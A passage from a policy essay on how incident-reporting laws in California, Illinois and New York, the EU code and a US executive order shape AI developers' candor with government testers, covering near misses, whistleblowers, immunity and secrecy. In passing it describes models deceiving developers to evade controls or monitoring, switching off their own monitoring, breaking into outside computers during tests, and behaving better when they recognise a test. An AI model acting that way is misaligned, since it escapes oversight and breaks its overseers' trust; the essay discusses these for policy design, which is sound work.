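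The exception may not reassure a cautious lawyer, though, because the ban covers any statement about catastrophic risk, which could include a remark to CAISI on the phone. A developer that isn't required to report an odd result makes no statement by staying silent, so the rule makes telling testers about the result slightly riskier than saying nothing.

### Near misses fall outside the definition

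Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require that someone has already been harmed. They are death or injury caused by theft of or tampering with a model, death or injury caused by loss of control, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". The states define that as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage.

Only the fourth kind covers near misses. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deciding whether an event qualifies takes several judgments, and each gives the developer a defensible reason not to report.

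The European code is somewhat broader. It requires a developer that signs it to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days, whether or not anyone was hurt.

The reporting periods also start at different points. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company that is slow to decide whether one has occurred gets more time. Illinois's 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York's period starts on the same test or when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. The reasonable-belief test makes it harder to delay the deadline by putting off a decision, but the developer has only three days to work out what it can safely put in writing.

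A developer that volunteers a near miss may get less protection than one that files a required report. California exempts reports of "a critical safety incident" from public records requests. A report of something less serious doesn't clearly qualify, so the developer would have to rely on other exemptions, such as those for trade secrets. Illinois has the same gap. Both states encourage voluntary reports about less powerful models, but neither invites reports of lesser incidents involving frontier models. A law meant to encourage candor would give volunteered information the stronger protection.

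### The voluntary framework has fewer rules

Executive Order 14409 provides for terms on how the government may use the models that developers share. Those terms could include a promise not to use what a developer shares to punish it, but the order doesn't explicitly mention one. The order also creates no right that a company could enforce in court. A developer that thought the government had broken the terms might still have a claim under its own agreement with the government.

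Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty* says that the government acted over a claimed jailbreak that other models could replicate, and that the action made the voluntary framework "coercive in practice". Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners.

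The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank critical of this administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The lack of published rules matters more for candor. If a developer's engineers find a jailbreak in their own model, they have no published rule to consult on whether reporting it to CAISI could get the model pulled. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls.

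The tester's position has since become less clear. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the tester's staff, who now work under the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the administration also announced an accord with the industry and another executive order on September 29. The accord is nonbinding, but on December 3 the two sides agreed on deadlines for four of its goals. One is to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

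The American arrangement is voluntary on paper, but it exposes a developer to consequences that no AI statute in the table specifies in advance. A candid developer might well be safer under a statute that caps fines and states clearly how officials may use its reports. This counts against the premise that developers talk because sharing is voluntary.

### Separating the tester from the enforcer

One common proposal is for developers to report their doubts to a body that can't punish them, as pilots do with NASA. The state laws don't really attempt this. Developers file with emergency and financial agencies that don't test models, and neither AISI nor CAISI automatically receives the filings. California may forward a report to the federal government, but its law doesn't mention foreign testers.

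Legislators would have to decide what the separation blocks. Suppose a developer tells AISI on Monday that its model has been evading a monitor, and a separate regulator could fine the company for the lapse. There are at least three possible rules:

- AISI tells the regulator nothing unless lives are at risk.
- AISI may tell the regulator, which can order a fix but can't use the developer's statement as evidence.
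- The regulator also can't use anything it found because of the statement, such as the monitoring logs.

Under the first rule, the regulator may never learn of a danger that it could have stopped. The third rule protects developers too much, because a company could make its own logs useless to the regulator by confessing to everything. The second rule seems the most sensible of the three, and is close to what Congress chose for hacking reports. Under the second rule, a developer would still take some risk by speaking, since the regulator would know which logs to ask for.

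None of these rules protects a developer from the cost of fixing the problems it reports. A delayed launch costs the developer just as much money when the delay is legally a precaution as when it is a punishment.

### A short compulsory list with protected reports above it

Several proposals combine a narrow duty to report with wider voluntary reporting. In 2024, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University argued for a hybrid of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Its follow-up paper, *AI Incidents: Key Components for a Mandatory Reporting Regime* (2025), lists what a mandatory report should contain, including the severity of the harm, technical data and the circumstances. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group Governor Gavin Newsom convened, recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms and updating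 it over time. California's law grew partly out of that report, and *Trust but Verify* credits the report with first outlining an approach in which government trusts developers to manage risks but can check their claims.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt et al., 2024) also proposes that developers report safety-critical information to government, other developers and outside experts, with more sensitive details going to fewer recipients. This could address a gap in reporting only to government, since a rival using the same flawed training method may need the warning sooner than an official does.

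Some supporters of a mandate argue that no voluntary system, however strong its legal protections, will get developers to report embarrassing near misses. Anthropic's disclosure of its models' break-ins in July suggests that this claim is too strong. But OpenAI's admission prompted that disclosure, and a law shouldn't depend on a competitor disclosing first.

The argument has more force for events that legislators can describe in advance. The compulsory list could include a model entering an outside organization's computers during a test or switching off its own monitoring, even if nobody was hurt, because these events are easy to define and recognize. It couldn't include an engineer's sense that a training run "looks wrong", because neither the company nor a regulator could prove whether every such feeling had been reported. Reports of that kind belong in the voluntary tier, which would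 work only if legislators gave it at least the secrecy that California gives compulsory reports and the limits on use as evidence that Congress gave hacking reports.

New York might be able to build part of this without another law. Its new office can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so it could plausibly set up a channel for reporting near misses. But the office couldn't promise that the attorney general would never use those reports.

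### A duty of openness

British financial firms must tell their regulators anything that the regulators would reasonably expect to know. A similar rule for AI would require developers to tell AISI anything about a model's risks that AISI would reasonably expect to know. This comes closest to compelling candor, and it would cover unusual findings that a fixed list of required disclosures would miss.

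It would also be the hardest duty to apply. Banks and their supervisors have learned together over decades what is worth mentioning, while AI researchers disagree about which odd results matter. A heavy penalty would give developers good reason to send AISI everything, as American banks did with suspicious transactions. Legislators could limit this by penalizing only deliberate concealment and having AISI publish examples of what it does and doesn't want to hear. They could tighten the duty once developers and AISI had some practice.

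New York's law includes a small part of the same idea by requiring each large developer to name two substitutes and a main contact, who is responsible for answering the government's inquiries. Goldman Sachs's London arm got into trouble because it had no reliable way to get information from the staff who had it to the staff who dealt with the regulator. Naming a contact establishes who talks to the government, but other staff still have to tell that person what they know.

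### Letting employees report

A whistleblower channel lets information reach the government even when the company doesn't want to share it. California protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with power to investigate. An employee who sues for retaliation only has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way regardless. Judges deciding whether to block a firing must consider how the firing might frighten other employees.

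Illinois copied most of the duties but left out these courtroom rules, so employees there have to rely more on the state's general whistleblower law. The Illinois law also mistakenly exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from records requests, when the whistleblower protections are in Section 20. A court would probably interpret the exemption as legislators intended, but an employee deciding whether to risk a career might not want to depend on a court ruling.

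These protections have two gaps when developers' staff talk to government testers. The first is that AISI, a foreign body, is on neither state's list of authorities to which staff can make protected reports. CAISI presumably counts as a federal authority, so a safety engineer in San Francisco could report a serious safety concern there with legal protection.

The other gap is that neither state's law protects an engineer who merely finds a result puzzling. Both laws are designed for employees who are fairly sure that their company is doing wrong, and they require reasonable cause to believe that there is a "specific and substantial danger" or a violation of the law. Candor with testers mostly involves people who don't yet know what they have found.

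Large developers in both states must also let safety staff raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The developer must update the employee monthly and share the reports with directors at least quarterly, which could bring concerns to people who can act on them. But the developer doesn't have to send the reports to the government, so AISI and CAISI might learn no more than the FAA did from the airlines' internal programs.

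### Objections to immunity and secrecy

Critics of protected reporting worry that it would shelter negligence. A company could run careless tests, report each accident promptly and never be held liable for any of them. The worry is reasonable, and one bill shows what a bad version of this protection might look like. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, would free a developer from liability for critical harms that it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A negligent developer would escape liability without having to tell the government anything new.

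But a law can protect a report without protecting the conduct it describes. Under the rules for reporting hacks, a victim can still sue and prove the case with other evidence. Legislators could also withhold protection from gross negligence and repeated failures, as aviation and pollution programs do, and from companies that report a problem only when an investigator is about to find it.

Immunity from these fines wouldn't make developers much more candid anyway. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. If the attorney general would discover one in four concealed incidents, a developer that hides one faces an expected fine of at most $250,000. By Kaplow and Shavell's rule, it will report the incident only if reporting costs less than that. The smallest companies liable to these fines take in about $1.4 million a day, so even a brief launch delay could cost more. Protection from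 lawsuits and publicity is probably worth more to developers than a waived fine.

Secrecy also has critics, since people exposed to a risky model have a strong claim to know about it. As a compromise, the states will publish anonymized totals once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because there are so few frontier developers, an anonymized incident may be either easy to trace or too vague to be useful. A better compromise might be to publish compulsory reports after the developer has fixed the problem and keep voluntary ones confidential for longer. Drug companies' reported reaction to the FDA's publication of rejection letters suggests that the longer confidentiality for voluntary reports matters.

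The reasons for keeping developers' reports secret don't apply to the testing rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that wants the White House to publish its testing framework, which large companies have read and most open-source developers haven't. Publishing the framework wouldn't reveal what any developer has reported, and it would probably make developers more candid, because they could check what the government may do with what they tell it.

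The objection hardest to answer is that a tester bound to secrecy may be useless to the enforcer. AISI could know that a model was dangerous while the body able to stop it did not, much as FAA offices failed to share what they knew about the 737 MAX. An exception to secrecy for emergencies would cover the worst cases. All three states already require a developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and legislators could require the same of the tester.

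Most AI dangers won't look imminent, though. If a model seems to behave better when it recognizes a test, that might be harmless or might be a sign of a serious problem. In such cases, it makes more sense to let the tester share its concern with the enforcer but restrict how the enforcer may use it. The enforcer could demand further tests or a fix, but couldn't fine the developer based on information the developer had volunteered. Developers would still lose time and money by speaking up, so some would stay quiet. The enforcer would therefore also need its own right to inspect test records.
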